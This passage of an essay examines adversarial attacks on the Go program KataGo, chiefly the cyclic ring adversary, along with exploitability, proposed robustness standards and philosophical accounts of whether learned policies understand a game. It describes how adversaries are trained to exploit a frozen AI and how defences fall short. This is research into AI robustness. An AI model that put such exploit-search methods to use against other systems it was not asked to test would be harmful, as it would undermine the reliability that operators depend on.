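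Such an adversary might exploit the search, because the move network plays both sides in the trials and a plan it would never play is unlikely to appear in them. If the value output were also wrong about the resulting positions, averaging 1,000 trials wouldn't correct the mistake. KataGo's search fails against rings for a similar reason. It is unknown whether Ataraxos has a weakness of this kind, but its code is public and its simulator is fast, so other researchers could look for one.

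### Hidden pieces and particular opponents

The belief network might seem to give Ataraxos a model of its opponent's mind. What it estimates is narrower. If *h* is an arrangement of hidden pieces and *o* is everything Ataraxos has seen in the game so far, the network approximates

$$P(h \mid o) \propto P_{\text{self}}(h)\,P_{\text{self}}(o \mid h)$$

Both probabilities on the right come from self-play, so the network estimates which pieces Ataraxos itself would probably have if it had made the opponent's moves.

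Suppose an opponent's unknown piece is equally likely to be a General or a Miner, a much weaker piece, and it advances towards one of Ataraxos's pieces. If Ataraxos would make this advance 60% of the time with a General and 20% with a Miner, its estimate that the piece is a General rises to 75%. But if the opponent is a habitual bluffer who advances equally often with both, the correct estimate is still 50%. Ataraxos would make the same error in the twentieth game as in the first, because it doesn't learn from one game to the next.

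A human player who noticed the habit would start to call the bluffs. Ataraxos gives up this advantage, but an opponent also can't teach it a false pattern and then exploit it. Its success against Niemeijer shows that a program can play superhuman Stratego without modeling how a particular person plays.

Its bluffs don't require such a model either. In Stratego, a player can threaten a strong piece with a weak hidden one and hope that the opponent retreats. If players only made threats with strong pieces, their opponents would always be right to retreat, so any policy that is hard to exploit must include some bluffs, as in the poker example. An agent can learn to bluff from wins and losses alone. Players told Sokota and colleagues that Ataraxos uses some familiar bluffs less than humans do but tries others that humans consider too risky. They also said that its movements give away little about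 its pieces.

Ataraxos developer Gabriele Farina says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that the program can stay surprisingly calm when its most valuable piece is exposed. A person in that situation has to hide their alarm, but a program that draws its moves from calculated probabilities may have no alarm to hide. DeepNash's developers were more careful with such language. Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that they said "bluff" and "deception" may refer to mental states their program can't have.

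### Low exploitability and understanding

Exploitability alone is a poor measure of understanding. In Lisý and Bowling's results, a player who folds every hand is less than a quarter as exploitable as any of the four competition programs. Folding limits losses but requires no knowledge of the cards, so nobody would say that this player understands poker better. Timbers and colleagues found a similar case in Leduc poker, where always folding had an exploitability of 1 and a policy produced by a few rounds of regret minimisation had 1.01. Their responder needed much more training to exploit the second policy, which at least took the cards into account.

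Near-perfect play doesn't settle whether an agent understands strategy either. In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit Texas hold'em, the version with fixed bet sizes, using counterfactual regret minimisation. Lisý and Bowling put the size of its strategy at 11 terabytes. During a game, such a program only looks up its situation in a table of stored probabilities and draws an action from them. Cepheus loses almost nothing even to the best possible counter-strategy, but someone who thinks understanding requires general concepts could reasonably deny that the table contains any.

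Low exploitability would tell us more about Ataraxos, because Stratego is far too large for a strategy to be stored in a table. An agent that no opponent could beat by much would have to choose well in a vast number of situations it had never seen, which would be hard to explain if it had no understanding of strategy. Low exploitability still wouldn't show which concepts the network uses or whether a human player would recognise them. The agent might also play badly from positions that its own earlier moves prevent, like the Chomp agent that played full games perfectly but made mistakes on random boards.

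## What a best response means for a learned policy

People who say KataGo fails to find the best response could mean four different things. Suppose White has almost surrounded a large ring of black stones, and KataGo, playing Black, can either save the ring or take territory elsewhere.

If "best" means best against the current opponent, the answer depends on that opponent. KataGo has to save the ring against the cyclic adversary, but against a player who will never notice the weakness, it can also win by taking territory. "Best" can also mean best against recent versions of KataGo. They also evaluate rings as safe and may never attack this one, so taking territory looks at least as good as saving it. A minimax player has to save the ring because some opponent could capture it. "Best" can also mean the best policy that a program could run with a given network size and number of visits. Such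 a program can't work out every position, but it should save the ring if another program of the same size would.

KataGo learns from games played by recent versions of itself. According to figures in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the network that lost to the original cyclic adversary came from a run that had produced about 2.9 billion training samples. By then, the network was learning only from the latest 68 million or so, about 2% of the total. This process did not prepare it for any particular unusual opponent.

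KataGo is neither a best response to the adversary nor a minimax player. It also plays worse than its budget allows, since the same network design learned to beat the adversary in most games after a little extra training, without more search per move.

KataGo isn't even a best response to itself. Treat a game of Go as a pair of games, one with each colour, so that any policy π scores 0 on average against a copy of itself. If π were a best response to itself, then

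$$u(\pi', \pi) \le u(\pi, \pi) = 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

If a policy is a best response to itself, no opponent can do better against it than its own copy does, so its exploitability is zero and it is a minimax policy. KataGo wins half its games against a copy of itself but loses 97% of its games against the cyclic adversary, so it is far from this ideal. Self-play gave it a policy that its own search could no longer easily improve, which is a much weaker property.

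### Safe play and punishing play

A minimax player protects itself against every opponent, so it may not exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. The share of winnings it misses depends on the game. The near-equilibrium method that took only about 30% of the available winnings in Leduc poker took 87% in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game that Timbers and colleagues also tested.

In Go, a minimax player can be just as indifferent when it is losing. Every move from a lost position has a minimax value of −1, so a trap has the same value as resigning. The cyclic adversary spends most of each game in lost positions and wins because it has learned which losing moves KataGo answers badly.

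The adversary has little reason to play well otherwise. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, define the best response as a set of equally good policies:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi)$$

A mistake that KataGo never punishes doesn't lower a policy's score against KataGo, so policies that make such mistakes can still be best responses to it. Training can settle on any of them.

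In the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a LessWrong post by the team behind the attack, an experienced Go player says that after the adversary reaches a winning position, it often blunders several times and is theoretically lost again before it finally wins. Human players who use the attack almost always close off the opponent's chances once they are winning. The commenter thinks the adversary has memorised what KataGo tends to do, which would also explain why it does much worse against other programs. The adversary's search seems to matter little, since Wang and colleagues found that it did best with 128 to 600 visits a move and that more didn't help.

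Lauffer and colleagues call a policy rational if it is a best response to at least one possible policy of the other player. This requirement is useful in cooperative games, where it stops an agent trained to find a partner's weaknesses from sabotaging the task, but it is too weak to identify a good Go player. An adversary that was a best response to KataGo would count as rational, as would "always paper" in rock-paper-scissors.

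### Why training leaves rare errors alone

Suppose that a flaw turns one winnable game in every 1,000 into a loss. Fixing it would raise the program's win rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the program wins about half its games, the standard error of its win rate over a million games is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0005$$

or 0.05 percentage points. The improvement is only two standard errors, so a developer who played a million test games could just about detect it. Over 10,000 games, the standard error would be five times as large as the improvement.

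KataGo's training adjusts the network to reduce its prediction errors rather than comparing win rates, but rarity has a similar effect there. Suppose the value head predicts +0.98, a 99% chance of winning, in 50 of the 250 positions of each affected game, and the program then loses. The squared error in each of these positions is (−1 − 0.98)², or about 3.9. Averaged over all training positions, the flaw adds

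$$3.9 \times \frac{50}{250} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0008$$

A value head that predicted 0 in every position would have an average error of 1. A tiny improvement in common positions can therefore reduce the average error as much as solving the rare ones completely. David Wu estimates that large vulnerable rings are probably at least this rare in ordinary games. Self-play may hide the flaw further, because the flaw does no harm unless the other copy takes advantage of it.

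An adversary can change how often a position that the program misplays comes up. The flaw lowers the program's win rate by roughly the probability of reaching that position multiplied by the probability of then losing a game it would otherwise have won. In ordinary play, the probability of reaching the position might be 0.001. If an opponent can force it in every game, that probability rises to 1 and the program almost always loses. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still lose 97% of its games to one weak player.

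### Positions that a minimax player never faces

Like Zhou and Riis's champion, a minimax strategy can play badly in positions that its own moves rule out. For example, if Black wins with perfect play and the strategy always opens in a corner as Black, it can make senseless moves in positions where Black opened in the centre.

The Penrose positions in chess, the Go positions with added stones and the puzzle Michael Dennis composed for KataGo may all be positions that a perfect player's own moves would prevent. A program that misjudges them lacks some general knowledge of the game, but these mistakes alone don't show that anyone can beat it from the normal starting position.

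This defence doesn't apply to rings. KataGo's games against the adversary started from an empty board, and its own moves helped to build the rings. The adversary's wins also can't all have come from games that KataGo was bound to lose. At 4,096 visits without the patch, KataGo won 2.7% of 1,000 games. If it played each colour half the time, it won no more than 5.4% of its games with either colour. Go can't end in a draw when White's compensation for moving second includes half a point, so one colour must win with perfect play, and KataGo lost nearly every game with that colour, whichever it is.

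Minimax play is a lenient standard for the colour that starts in a theoretically lost position. That player is guaranteed nothing, so a minimax strategy may fail to win even after the opponent blunders, which nobody would consider good Go. Zhou and Riis set a stronger standard by defining an expert as someone who plays correctly after every possible mistake by either player.

### Cycles and the convergence of self-play

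Rating systems such as Elo assume that one number can describe a player's strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if the result between any two agents is the difference between their ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the weaker versions before it, so self-play makes steady progress. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's wins and losses balance out across all opponents, and self-play can cycle through strategies without improving overall.

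The size of each part depends on which agents you include. Suppose KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats the cyclic adversary, and the adversary always beats KataGo. All three have an average score of 0, so the game looks purely cyclic. If we add 97 ordinary players who all lose to KataGo and beat the adversary, KataGo's average score rises to 0.98 and the adversary's falls to −0.98. These ratings predict that KataGo will easily beat the adversary, even though the adversary always wins.

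Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a seemingly inferior agent may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before the attack, KataGo seemed to rank above professionals, and professionals above amateurs.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that such cycles are common among players of middling skill but become rarer near the top. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. Each strategy in this cycle identifies itself with a code in its early moves. The players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other deliberately loses. These strategies are very poor at Go, so we can't conclude much about strong play from the proof.

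To study skill more directly, they sampled about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including Go on a three-by-three board. The cycles did shrink as skill increased. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in records of human chess games, with the most non-transitivity at ratings between 1300 and 1700.

KataGo's adversary doesn't fit this picture well, because it plays like a novice and beats a program near the top. But the sampling method was unlikely to find such an agent, because it didn't train any agent to beat a particular opponent. It varied the agents' search depth and random seeds, and added some agents that played to lose.

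The adversary also complicates how Czarnecki and colleagues sort agents into levels. Their method finds an equilibrium mixture of all the agents, puts the agents in that mixture on the top level, removes them and repeats with the rest. With KataGo, an amateur and the adversary, the equilibrium uses each about a third of the time, so all three belong on the top level. Cycles may become rarer among players who try to play well in general, but this wouldn't protect any of them from an opponent trained specifically to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for training algorithms than for people.

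They also prove that an agent will move up a level if it learns to beat every member of a complete level. In their experiments, training against a small population cycled through strategies, but training against a large enough population led to the best strategies in almost every real game. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population was large enough. The theorem explains why varied opponents help, but it doesn't provide a practical training method because nobody can list all the Go policies on one level.

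In principle, a program could also reach perfect play in Go without a varied population. Because both players see the whole board, a program that could visit and store every position could work out the right moves backwards from the end of the game. Real programs visit only a tiny fraction of positions, so their training can miss important ones even if it never cycles through the same strategies.

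The nine rounds of attack and defence suggest that incomplete coverage was a larger problem for KataGo than training that went in circles. Both sides could usually still beat their earlier opponents, whereas circular training should have made each side lose some of its old skills. The defenders also still had gaps.

### Are KataGo's forecasts coherent?

A coherent forecaster's estimates shouldn't move in a direction that the forecaster could have predicted. If you expect to think tomorrow that your chance of winning is 50%, you have no good reason to put it at 99% today. For a win estimate *p*, this means that

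$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at time } t] = p_t$$

KataGo's estimates against the cyclic adversary seem to break this rule. They stay above 99% for most of a typical game and then collapse, and anyone who knows the opponent can predict the collapse. Wang and colleagues measured the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A 50% forecast has an error of 0.69, while a 99% forecast of a win has an error of 4.6 if KataGo loses. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average error didn't approach its self-play level until 40 to 50 moves before the end.

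This alone doesn't prove that KataGo is incoherent, because its value head learned to predict games between copies of KataGo. If neither copy would attack the ring, the ring's owner might win 99% of those games, and the forecast would be accurate for self-play even though it is wrong for this opponent.

Large swings within a game are harder to excuse. If a coherent forecaster's estimate is *p*, the probability that it will ever fall to *q* or below is at most

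$$\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In the game where KataGo's estimate swung wildly during a ko fight, which Wang and colleagues picked at random, it first fell from 91% to below 1% and then swung between the extremes three more times. The formula allows the first fall with a probability of at most 1 in 11. Each of the three later swings has a limit of 1 in 99. A coherent forecaster would therefore expect such a sequence less than once in ten million games:

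$$\frac{1}{11} \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^3 \approx \frac{1}{10{,}700{,}000}$$

The ko fight may have made the result depend on each move, but a coherent forecaster would have allowed for this and given less extreme estimates. So would a forecaster with limited time to calculate, if it accounted for the unreliability of its calculations. Leela Chess Zero shows a similar fault without an adversary, since its estimate can fall sharply after the move it has just recommended.

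Exploitability and incoherence are separate faults. A program that always resigns and always gives itself a 0% chance of winning makes perfect forecasts, but anyone can beat it. Another program could play perfectly with badly wrong estimates, as long as it ranked the moves correctly. KataGo's losses show that it is exploitable, but the evidence that it is incoherent comes from changes in its estimated chance of winning.

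### Three standards of robustness

Exploitability hardly distinguishes one Go program from another. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, it either wins every game with the theoretically winning colour or loses to at least one sequence of moves. Averaged over both colours, its exploitability is exactly 0 or 1. Every program anyone can build today almost certainly scores 1. Timbers and colleagues say exploitability isn't a meaningful measure for such programs.

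Adam Gleave, who managed the attack on KataGo, recalls in the LessWrong comments that before the project began, about half of the people who gave him their opinion thought he was very unlikely to find a weakness. The rest thought weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. They were right that KataGo had weaknesses, but nobody knew how hard they would be to find or how simple the mistakes would look to a person.

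*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes three standards that address these questions. Under one of them, a program is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not take over some of its moves and reliably get a much better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person doesn't need hindsight. The person has to make the better move on purpose, which excludes beginners who happen to stop an attack by wasting moves on capturing dead stones.

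The standard applies only to a stated set of opponents. Without that limit, no program could pass, because one could imagine an opponent that resigns whenever it detects a human at the board and is otherwise unbeatable.

All the Go programs in the study fail this test, even when the human is an amateur. Tseng and colleagues think that an amateur would almost always capture the group inside the ring in time, or decline to offer the gift. Gleave told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had started calling such programs "typically superhuman".

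One weakness of this standard is that stepping in at a critical moment gives the person a hint, just as a chess player finds a sacrifice more easily in a puzzle book than in a game. But the hint probably doesn't explain much of the human advantage against rings, because many amateurs would probably notice the danger without help long before the capture.

The second standard is the amount of computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. The adversary may not use more computation per move than its victim. To win half the games, an attacker never needs more training computation than the victim did, because a second copy of the victim would win half. The successful attacks on KataGo and its repaired convolutional versions used between 5% and 26% of the victim's training computation.

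These figures are only upper limits, since nobody can try every attack. Luck also affects them. Gleave recalls that after his team patched the passing fault, they considered cancelling the training run because the new adversary was making no progress. They let it continue only because they had idle processors, and a few days later it found a strategy that worked. If they had stopped, KataGo would have looked much more robust than it was. The standard also measures the effort needed to find an attack, not the effort needed to use it, and Kellin Pelrine needed only some game records and practice to use this one.

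The third standard is how quickly a program recovers when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare its progress against an adversary with its progress against a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. None of the repaired programs did well against the strongest adversaries, which took more search to beat than the copy did. For example, when the May 2024 version of KataGo searched 16 times as many positions, the adversary's win rate fell only from 75% to 56%.

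The programs recovered much faster from the gift and bamboo-joint attacks. By this standard they are fairly robust to both, although an amateur would have avoided the same mistakes without deep search. A program can therefore correct a fault by calculation and still lack the simple knowledge that would have prevented it. The failure against rings is more serious because neither the network nor a lot of search reliably corrects it.

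### Frozen programs and players who learn

All these attacks used a victim that couldn't learn. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one person imagines training an adversary by consulting a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, then using the adversary's strategy against Carlsen himself. They consider it debatable whether you would really have beaten him. Another commenter replies that preparing with a computer is normal, and that they would happily play a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings. Carlsen might have an answer ready, or at least find one before the next game.

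An adversary that wins 97% of the time against a frozen program will win about 970 games out of 1,000. Against a human who worked out the defence after five losses, the same trick might win only those five. Over many games, a player that started with KataGo's weakness but could learn would therefore do better than KataGo's loss rate suggests.

Learning wouldn't make a player impossible to exploit. Game theorists can treat the whole match as one long game, in which a policy chooses each move based on all the earlier games. A human's way of learning is then part of the human's policy, and an attacker who could reset the human's memory and replay the match could look for weaknesses in how the human learns. Nobody can do this to a person, but anyone with a copy of KataGo can reset it and replay games against it. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* points out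 that a program that kept retraining would be much harder to attack.

KataGo's developers retrain it over months, not between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program update itself while an adversary is still learning to attack it, though they didn't test this. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, which is somewhat encouraging. But new versions of an attack can take much less compute to develop than the original, and the program would still lose games while it learned.

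The ability to learn also can't explain the first loss, because the amateur who takes over from KataGo under the human-robustness standard doesn't need to have seen the attack before.

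## What understanding means for a learned policy

An amateur who takes over from KataGo can save the ring of stones by counting its liberties. Because KataGo lets the ring be captured, many people conclude that it doesn't understand what a liberty is. Whether this follows depends on what understanding requires. Philosophers have given several answers, and KataGo's losses matter a great deal under some of them but are irrelevant under others.

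### Predicting a program by its beliefs

Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance means working out its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance means assuming that every part works as designed, as when a typist expects the bell to ring near the margin. The intentional stance means expecting the move that would be best for a player with the computer's goals and information. The best chess computers of the time were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so Dennett thought an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent person.

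On Dennett's approach, there is little point in asking whether a chess computer really has beliefs, because you will predict the same moves whether you speak of its beliefs or its stored information. Dennett was writing about beliefs and desires, but the idea extends to understanding. KataGo would understand Go to the extent that people can predict its play by assuming it knows what matters in the game. It could understand Go in this sense and still be very unlike a person. Dennett called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine did nothing but play chess.

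In ordinary games, assuming that KataGo will find a good move works well. When the adversary surrounds a ring, the same assumption leads us to predict wrongly that KataGo will save it. Dennett expected such failures wherever a design has a weakness. He also noted that when people surprise us, we first suppose that they lack some information, and only later doubt that they are rational. We could likewise say that KataGo believes the ring is safe. This explains why it plays elsewhere and puts its chance of winning above 99%.

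But KataGo's input includes every stone on the board, and the stones' positions determine the number of liberties. Dennett held that beliefs are useless for prediction unless we also assume that the believer draws the obvious conclusions from them. To explain why KataGo doesn't draw them, we have to return to the design stance and look at its network and training games. Kellin Pelrine, who beat KataGo with the ring attack, in effect used both stances, expecting strong play everywhere except around the ring.

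Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a way to measure how well such descriptions work. He imagines a picture made of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots changed at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It usually takes fewer to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. If a fraction *n* of the dots are wrong, information theory puts the cost of listing the exceptions at about

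$$900\,\bigl[-n\log_2 n-(1-n)\log_2(1-n)\bigr]$$

bits. That is 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 if 25% are. At 50%, it is 900, and the pattern has disappeared. Between these extremes, the bars are still there but tell you less and less about the picture.

The same measure applies to games. Dennett remarks that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves. That still saves log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move, or 133 bits over 40 moves. "KataGo plays Go well" is a useful description for the same reason, and KataGo's mistakes about rings are exceptions to it. If all these mistakes occur because KataGo treats large rings as safe, one added statement covers them and the whole description stays short, roughly as the blind-spot view holds. If David Wu is right that the ring attacks exploit many different errors, the list of exceptions is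 longer.

The result also depends on which games we want to describe, and Dennett's test includes no rule for choosing them. Vulnerable rings are so rare in ordinary games that the exceptions hardly matter, but an exception decides nearly every game against the cyclic adversary.

Some philosophers reject any test based only on behaviour. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could, in principle, hold an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and that such a machine would have no intelligence. The poker program Cepheus, which plays limit Texas hold'em almost perfectly from stored probabilities, comes fairly close to Block's machine in one small domain. If Block is right, we also need to know how KataGo produces its moves.

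### Having the concept of a liberty

Another approach is to ask whether KataGo has the concepts that Go players use. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* describes learning Go largely as getting better at recognising liberties, live groups and dead groups. Go has so few basic ideas that its author had felt certain any superhuman program must have learned them, but concluded after the ring attack that KataGo had learned something similar, which worked well enough in training but could fail under attack. The piece counts this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts.

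In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that having a concept requires being able to combine it freely with one's other concepts, a condition known as the generality constraint. Someone who can think that John is happy, and who has the concept of being sad, must be able to think that John is sad. Likewise, a player who has the concepts of a ring and of being short of liberties must be able to think that a ring is short of liberties.

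Evans required only that people be able to have such thoughts, not that the thoughts be correct. A beginner who counts five liberties instead of four still knows what a liberty is. KataGo may meet Evans's condition in a minimal way, because its estimates eventually reflect the loss of a ring. Its losses are evidence that it lacks the concept only under a stronger condition, such as applying the concept correctly in most cases where the thinker has all the relevant information. KataGo meets that condition for ordinary groups but not for large rings.

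Perhaps KataGo has a slightly different concept. If Wu's theory of the miscount is right, the network calculates a quantity *c* that is related to a group's true number of liberties, *L*, as follows:

$$c(g) = L(g) \ \text{if } g \text{ contains no large ring}, \qquad c(g) > L(g) \ \text{if it does}$$

Ordinary training games contain almost nothing that would distinguish *c* from *L*. Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle when he defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald anyone examines before that time is both green and grue, so the observations alone can't show which word we should use to predict the color of emeralds after it.

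Cameron Buckner applies Goodman's puzzle to neural networks in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). Adversarial examples are inputs designed to fool a network. For example, a network may answer "gibbon" when shown a photograph of a panda with changes too small for people to notice. Ilyas and co-authors trained a new network only on images altered in this way, with the seemingly wrong labels, and it still classified ordinary photographs correctly. The features that fooled the first network must therefore have carried real information, rather than being meaningless noise as some researchers had thought.

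Buckner suggests that some of these features are artefacts, regular patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world, rather than noise or facts about the object. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch. A listener who understands why can infer something about the train's speed, but one who thinks the horn itself has changed is misled. A liberty count that grows as information travels around a ring would be an artefact in this sense. The count is useful in nearly every game, and it goes wrong because of how the network passes information along.

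Buckner recommends identifying artefacts by studying the same data with very different methods, since a pattern that all of them find is less likely to come from any one of them. Tseng and colleagues did something similar when they trained a vision transformer, and it misjudged rings too. Both kinds of network treat the rings as safe even though the adversary captures them, which suggests that they share a source of error, probably the scarcity of rings in self-play.

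Buckner also warns against assuming that a feature is worthless because people can't understand it. He thinks progress in Go was slow for so long because the game depends on complex patterns spread across the board, which networks may detect and people may not. Testing only for human concepts could therefore miss much of what KataGo has learned.

### Reasons, principles and altered cases

A player can apply a concept correctly without knowing why a move works, but many philosophers think that understanding requires grasping the reasons. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. A student who has only memorised a proof may be unable to solve a similar problem.

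Researchers who study animals have to test for understanding without asking questions. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes a crow named Betty, who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Betty had never handled wire before, so some researchers thought she understood what hooks do. But she sometimes shaped one end of a tool and then tried to use the other, and biologists later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools as part of their normal behaviour. Her understanding may therefore have been less general than her single success suggested.

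Halina applies two standards from this research to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The first is the ability to try out actions mentally before taking them. Halina thinks AlphaGo meets this standard because its tree search can simulate a move and reject it if it leads to a loss. The second is general knowledge that carries over to new situations, which she thinks AlphaGo lacks. People can adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, but AlphaGo could not because it had trained only on the standard game.

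Rule changes are an awkward test of whether a program understands ordinary Go, because AlphaGo had no way to receive the new rules. A person who hadn't been told about the corner bonus would play badly too. Large rings are a fairer test, since the rules and the board stay the same. A ring is also in danger for the same reason as any other group: the opponent can fill its last liberties before the owner can escape or capture something. A player who grasps this reason can apply it to a ring of any size. KataGo's failures, especially its losses to larger rings after training on smaller ones, are therefore stronger evidence under this account than under Dennett's.

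Gary Marcus's reading of the defeats is closest to this account. He had wondered how well AlphaGo would cope with strange styles of play outside its training games, and he sees the ring attack as an answer. He compares KataGo's mistakes to those of driverless cars and chatbots in unusual situations, and points out that the "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, not depth of understanding. The losses support his doubts about how well such systems generalise to unusual situations, but KataGo can still generalise to some extent, because it plays well in countless ordinary positions that no one has seen before.

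Requiring a spoken explanation as well would be too strict. Halina notes that Go professionals often credit their moves to intuition, and that people have long described Go as something they play well without knowing how. She also thinks human concepts can get in the way. Players learn the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo used an opening sequence with repeated moves on that line, and professionals took it seriously. Halina concludes that AlphaGo changed how people think about Go without having the general understanding that humans and some animals show.

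### Arguments that no computation understands

In John Searle's view, no game result could show that a program understands anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook. The man follows the rules to answer questions passed in to him in Chinese, and his answers seem fluent. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand a word, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it too only manipulates symbols by their shape. He later gave the example of a man who follows rules like these and plays good chess without knowing it.

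Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument often reply that the whole system, including the rulebook and the room, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand. KataGo's mistakes with ring-shaped groups of stones don't help settle this dispute. If Searle's argument is sound, KataGo wouldn't understand Go even if it never lost, and the mistakes can't repair the argument if it is unsound.

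Roger Penrose's argument starts from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement *G* for which

$$F \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$$

The formula means that *G* is provably equivalent, in *F*, to the claim that *F* has no proof of *G*. If *F* is consistent, *G* is true but *F* can't prove it. Penrose argues that mathematicians can still see that *G* is true, so their understanding can't consist of running a program equivalent to *F*. The usual objection is that they can see this only if they know that *F* is consistent. If human reasoning follows a very complicated program, people may be unable to check its consistency.

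Penrose also illustrates his view with chess. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he describes a position in which the computer Deep Thought had an unbreakable wall of pawns but opened it to capture a rook, and so lost the game. The capture was poor judgement, but a program that solved every such position wouldn't refute his argument from Gödel's theorem.

The "AI effect" is the habit of deciding, once a computer can do something, that the task never needed intelligence. In *The AI effect today*, Primož Krašovec (2025) gives the example of critics who belittled AlphaGo's success. He suspects the effect arises because people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and can't easily imagine one without the other. He prefers to define intelligence as the ability to make effective decisions independently in response to an environment, which doesn't require awareness.

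This criticism applies to anyone who treated Go as a test of intelligence until 2016 and then stopped. It doesn't apply to Searle, who never thought that winning games would be enough, or to the complaint about KataGo and rings, which doesn't rely on a new standard. Teachers expected Go players to count liberties long before computers could play.

### Competence and performance

People also make mistakes about things they understand. Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance helps to separate such mistakes from ignorance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance as the behaviour we observe when a system uses it.

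*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", so this is a failure of performance. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on something. They probably expect objects to fall and can't yet control their hands well.

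A fairer test sometimes confirms a difference in ability. Because chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the only obstacle to learning language.

Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should take the same care, and suggests three ways to do so. The first is to give the machine human limitations. For example, Elsayed and co-authors altered images to fool networks that received their input through a model of the human eye, and the images also fooled people who saw them briefly. The second is to give people the machine's limitations. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd, but people tend to agree with the label when they have to choose from a similar list. The third is to adapt the test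 to each side, as researchers do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

Firestone's article includes one difference between people and machines that neither poor eyesight nor a strange choice of labels could explain. Kim and co-authors trained nine convolutional networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching or one enclosed the other, but they did barely better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

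Some of these checks also count against other explanations for the ring failure. KataGo receives an exact copy of the board, so it can't have overlooked a stone as a tired person might. Lack of time isn't the whole explanation, since even very deep searches sometimes failed to save the ring. The network's design doesn't make rings impossible to judge either, since a little extra training taught the same network to beat the adversary. The original network apparently lacked knowledge of those positions, which in Firestone's terms makes its failure one of competence.

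Leela Chess Zero's "forgotten" puzzles, in which later layers override the right move found by earlier layers, are a better example of a failure of performance. No one has found a correct evaluation of the ring inside the original KataGo that later layers override in this way.

The comparison is still partly unfair, because an adversary trained against KataGo selected the ring positions for how badly KataGo plays them, and nobody has searched as hard for positions that fool people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's word for judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Human players don't always count liberties when they should, so we need to know what experts do when a familiar idea misleads them.

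### When chess experts miss a better move

Psychologists call one such failure the Einstellung effect. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs that all had the same long solution. He then gave them a similar-looking puzzle that had only a short, simple solution, and 64% of them failed. In a control group that hadn't practised the long method, only 5% failed.

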